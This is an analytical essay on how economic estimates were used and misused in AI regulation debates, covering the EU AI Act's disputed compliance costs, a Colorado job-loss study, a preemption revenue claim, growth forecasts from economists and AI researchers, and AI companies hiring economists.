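Mueller defended his figure by telling Tech Monitor that the sectors named in the Act make up as much as 35 per cent of the European economy, and that the Commission's 10 per cent was arbitrary. But using 35 per cent gives €11 billion, about a third of his headline figure, even assuming that companies do none of the required work already. The 35 per cent is also a share of the economy, not of AI systems. CEPS pointed out that the Act covers particular uses within a sector, so a school's timetabling software would not count as high-risk merely because a school uses it.

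Mueller was right that the 10 per cent figure is weak. Renda and colleagues wrote that the proportion "is unknown" and would depend on the legal definition, and CEPS accepted that other researchers could challenge it. They also guessed how much to subtract for work companies already do, assuming that it could save them at most half the cost. They used an index of how much data each industry handles to decide which industries would save most. Mueller also asked why Europe needed the law if companies were already doing what it required. The Commission answered that people's safety and rights can't depend on companies' good will.

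Other disputed inputs affect the total cost less than the share of systems counted. Most of the experts consulted at a 2020 workshop told the study team that €32 an hour was too little for people who work on AI. Doubling that wage would raise the cost per system by 37 per cent, whereas counting 100 per cent of systems instead of 10 per cent multiplies the total by ten.

According to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), the Commission had considered a law with mandatory requirements for all AI. It preferred a narrower law, partly to keep costs down. So €31 billion is roughly what the study's method gives for an option the Commission had already rejected.

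### The Commission's own figure

The Commission wanted the law, so its estimate deserves the same checking. It put the cost of compliance at €100 million to €500 million by 2025, whereas its contractors' study estimated €347 million to €726 million for 2025 alone. The main difference is the cost per system, which the Commission put at 4 to 5 per cent of investment and the study put at 17 per cent, or 11 per cent after subtracting existing work. The Commission's executive summary gives no reason for the lower rate. It also puts verification at another 2 to 5 per cent but leaves this out of the total.

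The Commission thought that up to 15 per cent of systems might be high-risk. Combining that share with the study's 11 per cent gives a cost of about €1.1 billion for 2025, more than twice the top of the Commission's range. The Commission's error, if it was one, is much smaller than Mueller's, but it also favours the Commission's own position. The Commission also claimed that the Act would make customers trust AI more, but did not estimate what this would be worth. Mueller replied that there was no evidence of a "trust gap" for the law to close.

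### How "up to" became "at least"

The estimate for small companies changed more as people repeated it. The study put the cost of setting up a quality management system (the documented procedures a firm uses to check its products) and having one AI product assessed at €193,000 to €330,050. Maintaining the system would cost another €71,400 a year. CEPS suspected that Mueller had added the top of that range to one year's upkeep to get his "up to €400,000". The Commission objected that the figures came from a medical devices expert who assumed a 100-person company starting from nothing, twice the size of the small firm in Mueller's example. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff also defended leaving this cost out of the official assessment, on the grounds that most companies that make AI already have such procedures.

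Mueller calculated that €400,000 would take about 40 per cent of the profits of a business with a turnover of €10 million. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, used the same figures in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, which asked for a substitute assessment by the Parliament. He made the assumption of a 10 per cent profit margin explicit, but he wrote that the system would cost "at least €400,000", whereas Mueller had given that figure as the maximum.

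The 40 per cent figure was still in use in 2026, when EU institutions were negotiating a package to simplify the Act. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), who heads the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, argued for delaying the high-risk rules and moving makers of machinery and medical devices to a lighter regime. She put a small company's initial costs at €320,000 to €600,000 and wrote that they could take up to 40 per cent of profits. On Voss's assumptions about turnover and margin, €600,000 would take 60 per cent. According to Bonefeld-Dahl's footnote, half of that €600,000 is a yearly operating cost, though she counts it as an initial one.

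The €31 billion figure appears only in her headline, which an editor may have written. Her article gives her association's estimate of €3.3 billion a year, less than a third of the €10.9 billion that Mueller forecast for 2025. By the time she wrote, the five years covered by Mueller's forecast had passed, and the high-risk rules, which were expected to be so costly, had not yet begun to apply.

### One per cent in Colorado

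In the United States, the figures that opponents of state AI laws quote most often seem to come from a study of Colorado. In 2024 the state passed SB 24-205, which requires companies to guard against discrimination when they use AI for important decisions such as hiring or lending. The Common Sense Institute (2025), a think tank, fed several assumptions about the law into a commercial model of the regional economy. The model produced very different job losses for 2030:

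| Assumption | Jobs lost |
|---|---|
| Growth in venture capital falls by 17% | 328 |
| Growth in venture capital falls by 39.6% | 764 |
| Spending on technology for human resources rises by 10% | 1,480 |
| Growth of the whole technology sector falls by about 40% | 30,359 |
| Production costs rise by 1% in six industries | About 40,000 |

The two venture capital assumptions come from research on Europe after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. The amount raised per deal there fell by 39.6 per cent. The Institute applied that percentage to the growth of Colorado's entire technology sector to get its figure of 30,359 jobs. The research is about the size of investments in start-ups, so it is poor evidence for a fall of that size across a sector that makes up a fifth of the state's economy.

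The largest figure assumes that operating costs in six industries would rise by 1 per cent, a number that has no source. The Institute says it chose 1 per cent because data were scarce, and to show that "even a minimal cost burden" could do significant harm. But its own figures for human resources imply a far smaller burden. Companies spend about 1.5 per cent of their operating costs on human resources, and 8.4 per cent of that on technology, so a 10 per cent rise in the technology part would add about 0.013 per cent to operating costs, one-eightieth of what the Institute assumed. Banks and hospitals would have other costs under the law, since they also use AI to assess loans and patients. Even so, if the true burden were 0.1 per cent and the model's results scaled in proportion, the loss would be about 4,000 jobs.

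The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, claimed that rules similar to Colorado's would cost Florida $38 billion. The Common Sense Institute noted that this claim rested solely on an assumed 1 per cent drop in productivity, then applied the same assumption to Colorado to see what would follow. Crenshaw and Richards (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business association, presented this assumption as a forecast. They wrote that the Common Sense Institute "projects a 1% decline in productivity" in Colorado, and that the same decline nationwide could mean the loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of GDP by 2030. They used this forecast to argue that Congress should override state laws.

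A June 2026 opinion article published by the Colorado Chamber of Commerce (2026) said that "by one estimate" the law had put 30,000 jobs at risk, but didn't mention that the same study also had an estimate of 328. State officials were more cautious about a much easier question. Their fiscal note (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) says they "cannot estimate" how much the state would collect in penalties, because nobody knew how many cases prosecutors would bring.

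### Crediting one law with all of AI's gains

In May 2025, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. At a House hearing that month on the EU's AI Act, Heather (2025), in *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, cited PwC's estimate that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. Testifying for the US Chamber of Commerce, he warned that burdensome rules could make America lose its lead. PwC had estimated the gain from AI, but not how much of it any regulation would prevent. Someone could cite the same estimate to argue for rules that keep the public willing to use AI.

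Other advocates have used an estimate from the debate over privacy law. *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, cites a projection that the lack of a single federal privacy law costs the United States $98 billion to $112 billion a year. The figure illustrates what conflicting state laws might cost, but privacy laws apply to nearly every company that holds customers' data, and the projection does not estimate the cost of AI laws.

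In November 2025, supporters of overriding state AI laws hoped to attach a measure to the annual defence bill. *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) claimed that overriding these laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, or more than $2,500 for every adult citizen. The paper was published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

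Extra tax revenue makes up $561 billion of that sum. Trevor Wagener, CCIA's chief economist, started with a forecast from Penn Wharton, a group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI would raise American GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035, or about $660 billion that year. He multiplied each year's gain by 17.3 per cent, the usual share of GDP that the government collects, and added up ten years. The multiplication is correct, but he labelled the higher path "GDP With Federal Preemption" and compared it with a baseline that included none of the gain. He therefore counted all the extra tax from AI as a benefit of overriding state laws, as if AI would add nothing to the economy before 2036 without preemption.

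Wagener's reason is that he expects conflicting state laws to slow adoption so much that most of the gain would arrive after 2035. That would justify counting most of the gain, not all of it, and he offers no evidence for a delay that long. In the other part of his calculation, worth $39 billion, he assumes that uniform rules would increase government contractors' use of AI by 20 per cent. If we apply the same 20 per cent to the tax gain, that gain falls to about $112 billion and the total to about $150 billion. The 20 per cent is also an assumption, but both parts of the calculation would then use the same one.

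Wagener called his estimate conservative because it used Penn Wharton's forecast of AI's benefits, the lowest of four he had found. The estimate could still be too high if he attributed too much of those benefits to the law.

### Did the figures change anything?

In three disputes over AI regulation, the side with the most dramatic economic estimate lost, at least at first. Europe adopted the AI Act despite the €31 billion estimate. The Senate removed the ban on state AI laws from its budget bill on 1 July 2025, less than six weeks after Heather's testimony. Hung (2026) treats that decision mainly as a conflict between federal and state power. The defence bill later passed without the measure that CCIA had valued at $600 billion.

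Opponents of regulation have also won a dispute in which no cost estimate seems to have become central. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, after many Democrats in Congress had asked him to (Thierer, *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*).

Two delays came closer to what the people quoting the estimates wanted. When the Common Sense Institute published its study, Colorado's law was due to take effect in February 2026. Within three months, the date had moved to the end of June. The study may have helped, but legislators had already tried to amend the law earlier in 2025. In Europe, two parliamentary committees voted 101 to 9 to postpone the high-risk rules, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted in European Parliament*. The vote came five days after Bonefeld-Dahl's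 article, but a majority that large had probably formed earlier. The European Commission had argued for changing the timetable because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would make compliance more expensive for companies. Parliament adopted the agreed text in June, according to the Council of the EU's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

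Most of this fits the symbolic use of evidence, since people cited numbers to support positions they already held. There is little sign that the numbers persuaded anyone else, but it is hard to prove that they didn't, because a legislator who changed their mind over a cost estimate may never say so.

Estimates may have had more influence before the public argument began. Voss writes that the Commission's internal review body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, at first rejected the draft AI Act because it predicted high compliance costs, especially for small firms. If he is right, officials had to do more work on the law because of a cost estimate months before the €31 billion figure became public.

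### The case for having a number

Voss also makes the best argument for estimating costs. When the Commission proposed the GDPR, he says, it calculated how much companies would save from having one law instead of many, but not what they would spend to comply. Legislators who see only the savings may assume that the cost is small. A rough estimate of €1 billion to €5 billion, with the share of high-risk systems stated alongside it, would have been more useful to them than no estimate.

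The dispute over the AI Act was also more productive than most. CEPS and Mueller could trace their disagreement to one input because the Commission had published its contractors' calculations. Voss then asked whether legislators should shorten the list of high-risk uses if it covered more than 10 per cent of systems, which is a question about the text of the law that a parliament can answer.

Everyone who published these estimates had an interest in the result. The Commission paid for a study of its own proposal, and the trade associations spoke for companies that would have to comply. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy with ‘warnings’* (2021) advised readers to look up a think tank's board members before believing its reports. This is sensible, and knowing who the members are may explain why an author picked one scenario over another, but it can't show whether the arithmetic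 is wrong. Readers could have found the problem with the €31 billion figure by adding up the study's yearly figures, without knowing who sat on the board. The Common Sense Institute, whose work business groups used most, was also the most open about where its numbers came from.

None of the American estimates subtracts the harm a law might prevent, such as a biased system rejecting a qualified applicant. The Common Sense Institute says it mostly left consumers out. The study for the Commission describes many such harms but estimates only the cost of compliance. Even with an accurate total, legislators would therefore know what a law costs but not whether it is worth having.

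The study's cost estimate of €29,277 per system is probably more useful to people drafting a law than any of the totals. Experts can debate the wage and hours used to calculate it. The totals also depend on how many systems the law covers, which depends largely on how legislators define "high-risk", so forecasting a total partly means predicting what the legislators themselves will decide.

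## Do economists have better grounds than AI researchers for forecasting AI's impact?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says that AI could push economic growth to about 10 to 15 per cent a year. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) call growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline. Amodei can see what unreleased AI models do, while Moll and Imas study how economies respond to new technology. Before planning for either figure, a government has to decide which kind of knowledge is needed to forecast growth.

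### Why governments listen to economists

Economists have an established role in government. The Congressional Budget Office estimates the cost of bills for Congress, the European Commission assessed the cost of the AI Act before proposing it, and central banks employ their own economists. In OUPblog's *The Influence of Economists on Public Policy* (2015), the sociologists Elizabeth Popp Berman and Dan Hirschman accept that policymakers often ignore economists' advice, but argue that economists still matter because their tools shape how policymakers think. For example, an official who asks how much an AI law would reduce growth is thinking about the law in economic terms, even if she ignores economists' estimates.

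Sharing a method also helps economists. Fourcade, Ollion and Algan (2015), in *The Superiority of Economists*, cite evidence that American departments train their doctoral students in much the same way. On panels that award fellowships across disciplines, economists tended to side with one another and were more confident than others in judging work outside their own field. An official who hears one answer from economists and five from sociologists will find the economists' answer easier to use. But some of this agreement may be no evidence that the answer is right, because Fourcade and colleagues suggest that it comes from the unusually strong influence a few top departments have over hiring.

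Economists also tend to rely on one another's work. In 1997, 81 per cent of citations in economics went to other work in economics, compared with 52 per cent for sociology. In a 2006 survey, 57 per cent of economics professors disagreed that knowledge from several disciplines is generally better than knowledge from one, compared with 9 per cent of psychologists, though only about 44 economists answered. Fourcade and colleagues connect economists' influence with their confidence that economics can fix the world's problems. That confidence is risky in a forecast about AI, since half of the question is about computer science.

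### Ten per cent, or four to five

Moll and Imas recommend asking how much richer we will be in 15 years, and only then working out the growth rate. People who do this, they expect, will choose lower rates. Compounding gives these results:

| Yearly growth | Where the rate comes from | Size of the economy after 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | US average per person over 150 years | 1.3 times today's | 1.8 times |
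| 4.7% | Within Moll and Imas's baseline | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | Amodei's lower figure | 4 times | 17 times |
| 15% | Amodei's higher figure | 8 times | 66 times |
| 30% | Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" | 51 times | 2,600 times |

None of these people said their chosen rate would last 30 years. The table shows how large a claim is, but it can't show that the claim is false.

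Moll and Imas don't doubt the technology. They think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, and they concede that nothing in growth theory keeps growth below 10 per cent. A textbook model with innocent-looking numbers will produce an explosion, because machines that replace workers remove the shortage of labour that normally slows growth. Their objection is that such models assume five things at once:

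- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on whatever AI makes cheap.
- Somebody can afford the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- No AI-driven cyberattack destroys a lot of value.
- AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

The two economists have bet money that US growth per person will stay below 15 per cent in every year through 2033. That is a much safer claim than their essay makes, since growth of 12 per cent would win them the bet but still count heavily against their forecast. They also say that they are "not making a forecast" and that the uncertainty is enormous, which is hard to reconcile with calling an outcome extremely unlikely.

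### How slow tasks hold back fast ones

The main economic argument against explosive growth is that the essential tasks that improve most slowly limit how fast an economy can grow. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, explains the version named after the economist William Baumol. When one industry becomes much more productive, its products get cheap and people spend a growing share of their money on things that haven't improved, such as health care and restaurant meals. This has already happened with farming, so if farm productivity doubled again tomorrow, measured GDP would barely change.

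In his 2026 article on AI and the economy, Jones gives a simple model with two kinds of task, one easy to automate and one hard. He sets the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily more of one task makes up for less of the other, at 0.5. Suppose the easy tasks make up a share s of the economy and machines make them m times as productive. His equation then implies that total output is multiplied by:

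1 / (s/m + 1 − s)

However large m becomes, the result can't exceed 1/(1 − s). Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) discusses a case in which all software, about 2 per cent of the US economy, becomes free. By this formula, output would rise by only about 2 per cent. If half the economy became 100 times as productive, output would only about double, which matches an example in The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* about an AI that speeds up writing but not construction. Jones points out that a desktop computer is now nearly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the 1970s, yet economists are not 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to choose the data and the hypothesis.

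In an earlier chapter with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones, Charles Jones showed that slow tasks can keep growth steady even when machines do nearly everything. He and Christopher Tonetti later estimated the resulting delay. Coey (2026) reports in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that they suggest output will be 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

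These results depend on the elasticity, and economists don't agree on its value. Korinek, Jones and colleagues also use 0.5 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026). They trace this value to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations and acknowledge that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. In the example where half the economy becomes 100 times as productive, an elasticity of 0.5 doubles output, but an elasticity of 1 multiplies it by 10 and an elasticity of 2 by about 30. Jones and Tonetti infer a value even lower than 0.5, which strengthens the argument for slow growth. Still, a forecast based on slow tasks depends on a number about as uncertain as the γ in Jones's model of extinction.

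The formula also assumes that people do no more of the slow tasks than before. If everyone whose work the machines took over moved to the slow half of the economy and were equally productive there, output would nearly quadruple instead of doubling.

Slow tasks limit the total gain from AI more than they limit how quickly it arrives. A doubling of output spread over 20 years adds about 3.5 per cent a year to growth, but the same doubling within five years adds nearly 15 per cent. Amodei could therefore be right about a short burst of growth even if Jones is right about the slow tasks. Economists have good historical reasons to expect AI to spread slowly, since factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. AI researchers reply that AI can work on its own obstacles. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) begins with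 that view, in which millions of automated researchers solve whatever is still preventing full automation. This might work for a task that is slow because nobody has built a good enough robot, but it is less convincing when the obstacle is a scarce material or a customer who wants a human being.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Moll and Imas cite Anthropic's own economists in support. Korinek and colleagues built a model in which AI takes over or assists a growing share of office and professional work up to 2030, and ran it under three sets of assumptions. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives the results:

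| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| US GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth | Less than half a point higher by 2030 | Twice the normal rate | 15% a year by 2030 |
| Workers' share of income, now about 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), people use AI for 4 per cent of tasks in the modest scenario and 12 per cent in the substantial one. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, nearly all of it without supervision, and creates essentially no new knowledge work for people. Anthropic thinks the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself.

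Growth reaches double digits only in the extreme scenario, as Moll and Imas write, but Korinek and colleagues chose the label "extreme" and attach no probabilities to the scenarios. The model shows what 15 per cent growth would require, so it can't be evidence that such growth is unlikely. It even weakens one of the five conditions, because faster invention adds well under 1 per cent to labour productivity in every scenario, yet growth still reaches 15 per cent in the extreme one. A short burst of growth may therefore not need an explosion in technology across the economy, although it would need AI to improve very fast.

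The model's omissions could make its results too high or too low. It has no advanced robots and little feedback from AI to research, and more than one economist who reviewed it thought it might underestimate technological progress. It also assumes somebody buys the extra output. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that people who lose their jobs normally spend less, which would reduce growth. Some reviewers wanted to call the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one already understated what the data show.

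Anthropic also surveyed 10,980 American adults and reports that the typical person's answers imply GDP will be 10 per cent higher by 2030 than it would be without AI. Respondents weren't asked to forecast GDP themselves. They answered questions about things like what AI will be able to do and how many people will use it, and the model converted their answers into a GDP figure. When another survey asked a smaller sample of the public to forecast growth directly, the median answer was 2.4 per cent a year up to 2030, roughly the current rate. Anthropic's figure implies that AI would add about 2.4 percentage points a year to ordinary growth. The surveys took place months apart, but some of the difference probably comes from the model, and a headline saying "the public expects" a 10 per cent gain would hide that.

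### The same questions for everyone

The survey that asked about growth directly is the best comparison of economists with AI experts so far. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, questioned 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a proven record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Participants forecast the American economy as they expected it to be, and again on the assumption of "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. These are the median forecasts of yearly GDP growth:

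| Group | 2025–2029 | The same, with rapid AI progress | 2045–2049 | The same, with rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The AI experts expected more long-run growth than the economists, but even assuming rapid progress, their median forecast was about half of Amodei's lower figure. Under the same assumption, the typical AI expert gave only a 10 per cent chance to growth above 9.3 per cent in the late 2040s. So Amodei and Moll's disagreement does not simply reflect a split between AI researchers and economists. Korinek, an economist, has produced more explosive figures than Amodei's. In his simulations with Suh, which Cunningham (2025) summarises, full automation within 20 years raises growth to about 18 per cent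 a year while wages collapse.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes most of the difference between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to AI researchers expecting artificial general intelligence when most economists don't. Cunningham likewise concluded that the disagreement is about AI, not economics. Coey attributes it to economists' belief in slow tasks. Karger and colleagues tested this by separating the sources of variation in economists' forecasts for growth up to 2030. About 79 per cent came from each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI progress, and 16 per cent from disagreement between economists about growth at that level. Disagreement about how fast AI would improve accounted for 0.3 per cent.

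That result favours Coey's explanation, with two caveats. It concerns disagreement among economists, so it doesn't explain why Amodei disagrees with them. The rapid scenario also combined software with robots, and two people who accepted it may have pictured different machines. But Moll and Imas fit the pattern well, since they accept the technologists' view of AI but reject their view of growth.

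The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* relies on weak samples. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 finished the survey, which took about eight hours. The final group included only two of the well-known economists they had invited, and only 27 participants worked in the AI industry. The survey pages also displayed past growth prominently, which may have pulled everybody's forecasts towards 2 per cent. To explain why they expected ordinary growth alongside great progress in AI, economists cited decades of delay with earlier technologies, an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of power and chips. An economist is likely to know more about all of these subjects than a machine-learning engineer.

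### Extinction and the demand for a model

Tyler Cowen's 2023 demand for a formal model of extinction risk follows from how economists are trained. Fourcade quotes a professor who complained that economists can't argue by example because their colleagues dismiss examples as "anecdotal". Many warnings about AI rely on comparisons with earlier technologies or with what intelligent humans did to other species, so economists can dismiss them on the same grounds without considering whether they are right.

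Jones, Growiec and Prettner have since met the demand for models of AI risk, but nobody has data on how an AI might escape control, so the models' results simply reflect the user's beliefs about the danger. The lack of a model isn't evidence of safety, since a danger can exist before anyone has modeled it.

Cowen now welcomes some evidence that isn't a formal model. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) recommends a thread about Karger and colleagues' survey of expert opinions. A fair reason to accept opinions about growth more readily than opinions about extinction is that anyone can later check growth forecasts against published GDP figures.

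What economists are used to studying also affects which risks they discuss. About two weeks after Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone at more than 10 per cent, the University of Chicago's Clark Center, which polls prominent economists, published a column by Duncan Weldon. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) opens with extinction and p(doom), remarks "Cheery stuff indeed", and moves on to overvalued shares, circular financing and the concentration of investment in a few companies, the largest of which look set to invest about $800 billion this year. The column doesn't give economists' judgement of the extinction risk it opens with, though Weldon doesn't say that extinction is impossible, and a column on markets has good reason to discuss markets.

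Growth forecasts can leave out extinction in a less obvious way. Karger and colleagues asked forecasters for a range with a 10 per cent chance that the result would fall below it and a 10 per cent chance that it would fall above. A forecaster who thought catastrophe had a 5 per cent chance could therefore give an optimistic range without contradicting herself. Some economists did mention existential risk in their written reasons, but the median range for growth with rapid AI progress in the late 2040s ran from 1 to 7 per cent. An official would be wrong to read that as the full range of outcomes economists consider possible. Anthropic's model excludes catastrophic risk altogether, as Korinek and colleagues state.

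### Who has been right so far?

Nobody can yet score the forecasts for 2030, but a 2022 tournament gives some idea of how well experts predict. In it, 169 subject experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and disease. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions with known answers. Both groups badly underestimated AI. On four AI questions, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7 per cent. One of these outcomes was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which the experts gave 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent.

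The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. The experts' forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air was 60 times too high, compared with 32 times for the superforecasters. These are only a few questions, and the climate experts were different people from the AI experts. But the AI questions were mostly about what a system could do in a test, while the climate questions were about cost and use in the real world, which is closer to forecasting GDP. People who know a technology well may be better at predicting its abilities but too hopeful about how soon it will be widely used.

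Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably. This supports giving more weight to the medians in Karger and colleagues' survey than to a single famous economist or chief executive. But a median will still be wrong if nearly everyone makes the same mistake, as they did about AI in 2022.

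An official could therefore ask AI researchers what systems will be able to do by a given year, and then ask economists how each level of ability would affect output and jobs. Economists are the better judges of adoption, prices and slow tasks, as long as they say which elasticity they used. Neither group has shown that it can estimate the chance of extinction. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had no consistent connection with how likely they thought extinction was, so a correct forecast of GDP in 2030 would give little extra reason to trust the same person's estimate of extinction risk. AI researchers can be more useful by explaining how a particular system might get out of control, and which tests would reveal it, than by giving a percentage.

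## Does it matter that AI companies employ the economists?

Charles Jones became an employee of Anthropic on 30 June 2026, on leave from Stanford. He disclosed the move in his article on AI and the economy in that summer's *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, and wrote in his author's note that Anthropic contacted him after the article was finished and in proofs. Nine days after he started, the US Federal Reserve named him one of three leaders of a task force on productivity and jobs.

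Two other economists in the dispute over growth had joined AI companies before him. Anton Korinek, the lead author of Anthropic's three scenarios, had sat on the company's ten-member council of economic advisers since June 2025, according to Hendrick's *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI’s Economic Impact on New Council* (2025). eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI’s Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society* reports that he took leave from the University of Virginia to join Anthropic's staff in March 2026, when it opened its in-house research body. Alex Imas, who wrote with Moll that growth above 10 per cent was extremely unlikely, became director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind in May, according to Blockchain.News' *Google DeepMind Hires AGI Economics Director* (2026).

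On 9 July, the day the Federal Reserve named Jones, Reuters reported that former Fed chair Ben Bernanke had joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint members of the company's board. Anthropic says that trustees own no shares and are paid only for their time. It says Bernanke will also advise on its economic research. He therefore has a weaker financial tie to the company than an employee does. The Next Web's *Anthropic puts the man who steered the Fed through 2008* (2026) notes that critics still question the trust's structure. A fellow trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since accepted an executive post at Anthropic.

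### Which studies come out

Honest research can still mislead the public if the economists' employer decides which studies to release. Suppose AI has no effect on wages in some occupation, and a company's economists run many sound studies of it, each with a standard error of 1 percentage point. If the company releases only the studies that happen to find a gain, the average published estimate will be a gain of about 0.8 percentage points, even though a referee could check every paper and find nothing wrong.

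The evidence that AI companies hold research back is mostly second-hand. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025, frustrated by limits on publishing certain kinds of work, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which relies on reporting by Wired. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". Wired's sources said at least one other team member had left. The limits did not cover everything, since Cunningham co-wrote research at OpenAI on how people use ChatGPT, according to *Tom Cunningham*, a profile by METR, the AI-testing group he later joined.

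OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, described the team's purpose differently in July 2026, writing that publishing quickly helps policymakers and business leaders act while they still have time to decide, as the Washington Post reported in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026). That is a good reason to publish quickly, but it doesn't answer the complaint that some findings are never published.

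Brad Carson, who chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic and by employees of leading AI firms, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the tech industry would not let them publish. He compared them to people who go to work for Exxon and can't write what they want about climate change. Carson would not name the firms, so nobody can check what the papers contained or why the companies stopped them. But he is a more believable critic than a rival would be, because his fund takes money from the industry.

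There is a precedent in social media, where employees at companies such as Facebook and YouTube have alleged over the past decade that their employers kept research on possible harm to users private, or have leaked documents suggesting this. Neither these cases nor those at AI companies show how much working for a company shifts the average result, because outsiders cannot count the unreleased studies.

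### Which questions get asked

A company can also influence research by choosing the topics, which leaves no blocked paper to leak. Pamela Mishkin led OpenAI's economic research team for a time and left the company in May 2026. She told Tiku that AI companies sometimes focus on a future in which machines replace every worker, and so neglect less dramatic effects such as worse jobs or employers using AI to justify restructuring.

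Anthropic will also influence what outsiders study. In June it promised $200 million for research on AI's economic impact, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pledges $200M to research AI's economic impact* (2026). Six weeks later, Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) listed five priorities: AI in the workplace, retraining, income support, giving workers a stake in AI's profits, and public investment. Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, so the fund could support roughly 7 to 40 projects.

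All five priorities are about coping with the disruption AI may cause, and none covers whether companies should develop it more slowly. Much of the money will go to testing ideas from Anthropic's policy proposals. But some of those ideas would cost AI companies money, such as the taxes on corporate profits, computing power and automation that the fund is willing to compare. The agenda also welcomes proposals outside the five areas and asks for partners who will share what they learn at key milestones. It doesn't say whether researchers will control their own analysis and publish without the company's approval. A written guarantee of both would have been easy to give and would have removed one obvious reason for suspicion.

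The prospect of a job may affect economists who never take one. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor who has vowed never to work for a big tech company, told Tiku that most people on his old floor at MIT had some idea of a future at Anthropic. He thinks this can narrow the research they do and the policies they recommend. If he is right, comparing company economists with university economists would understate the industry's influence, because the industry would have influenced both groups. Casper is relying only on his impression, and he would accept AI companies' money if it came through a third party.

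Molly Kinder, who studies AI's effect on workers, told Tiku that few experts understand the technology well and also have the public's trust. She said the public loses something if those who join companies can't speak freely. Lawmakers who want an independent opinion on Anthropic's scenarios can no longer ask Jones or Korinek for one.

### What only the companies can see

The companies can offer useful information in return. Anthropic says its institute has information "that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess" and promises to report candidly on what it learns. For example, in a July 2026 essay, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, identified jobs in which people use Claude, the company's AI model, to automate a large share of the tasks. He then looked at official unemployment figures and found that unemployment among workers in those jobs had not worsened relative to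 other workers. He could not have identified those jobs from government statistics alone. Anthropic has published data on how people use Claude, so outsiders can check some of this work.

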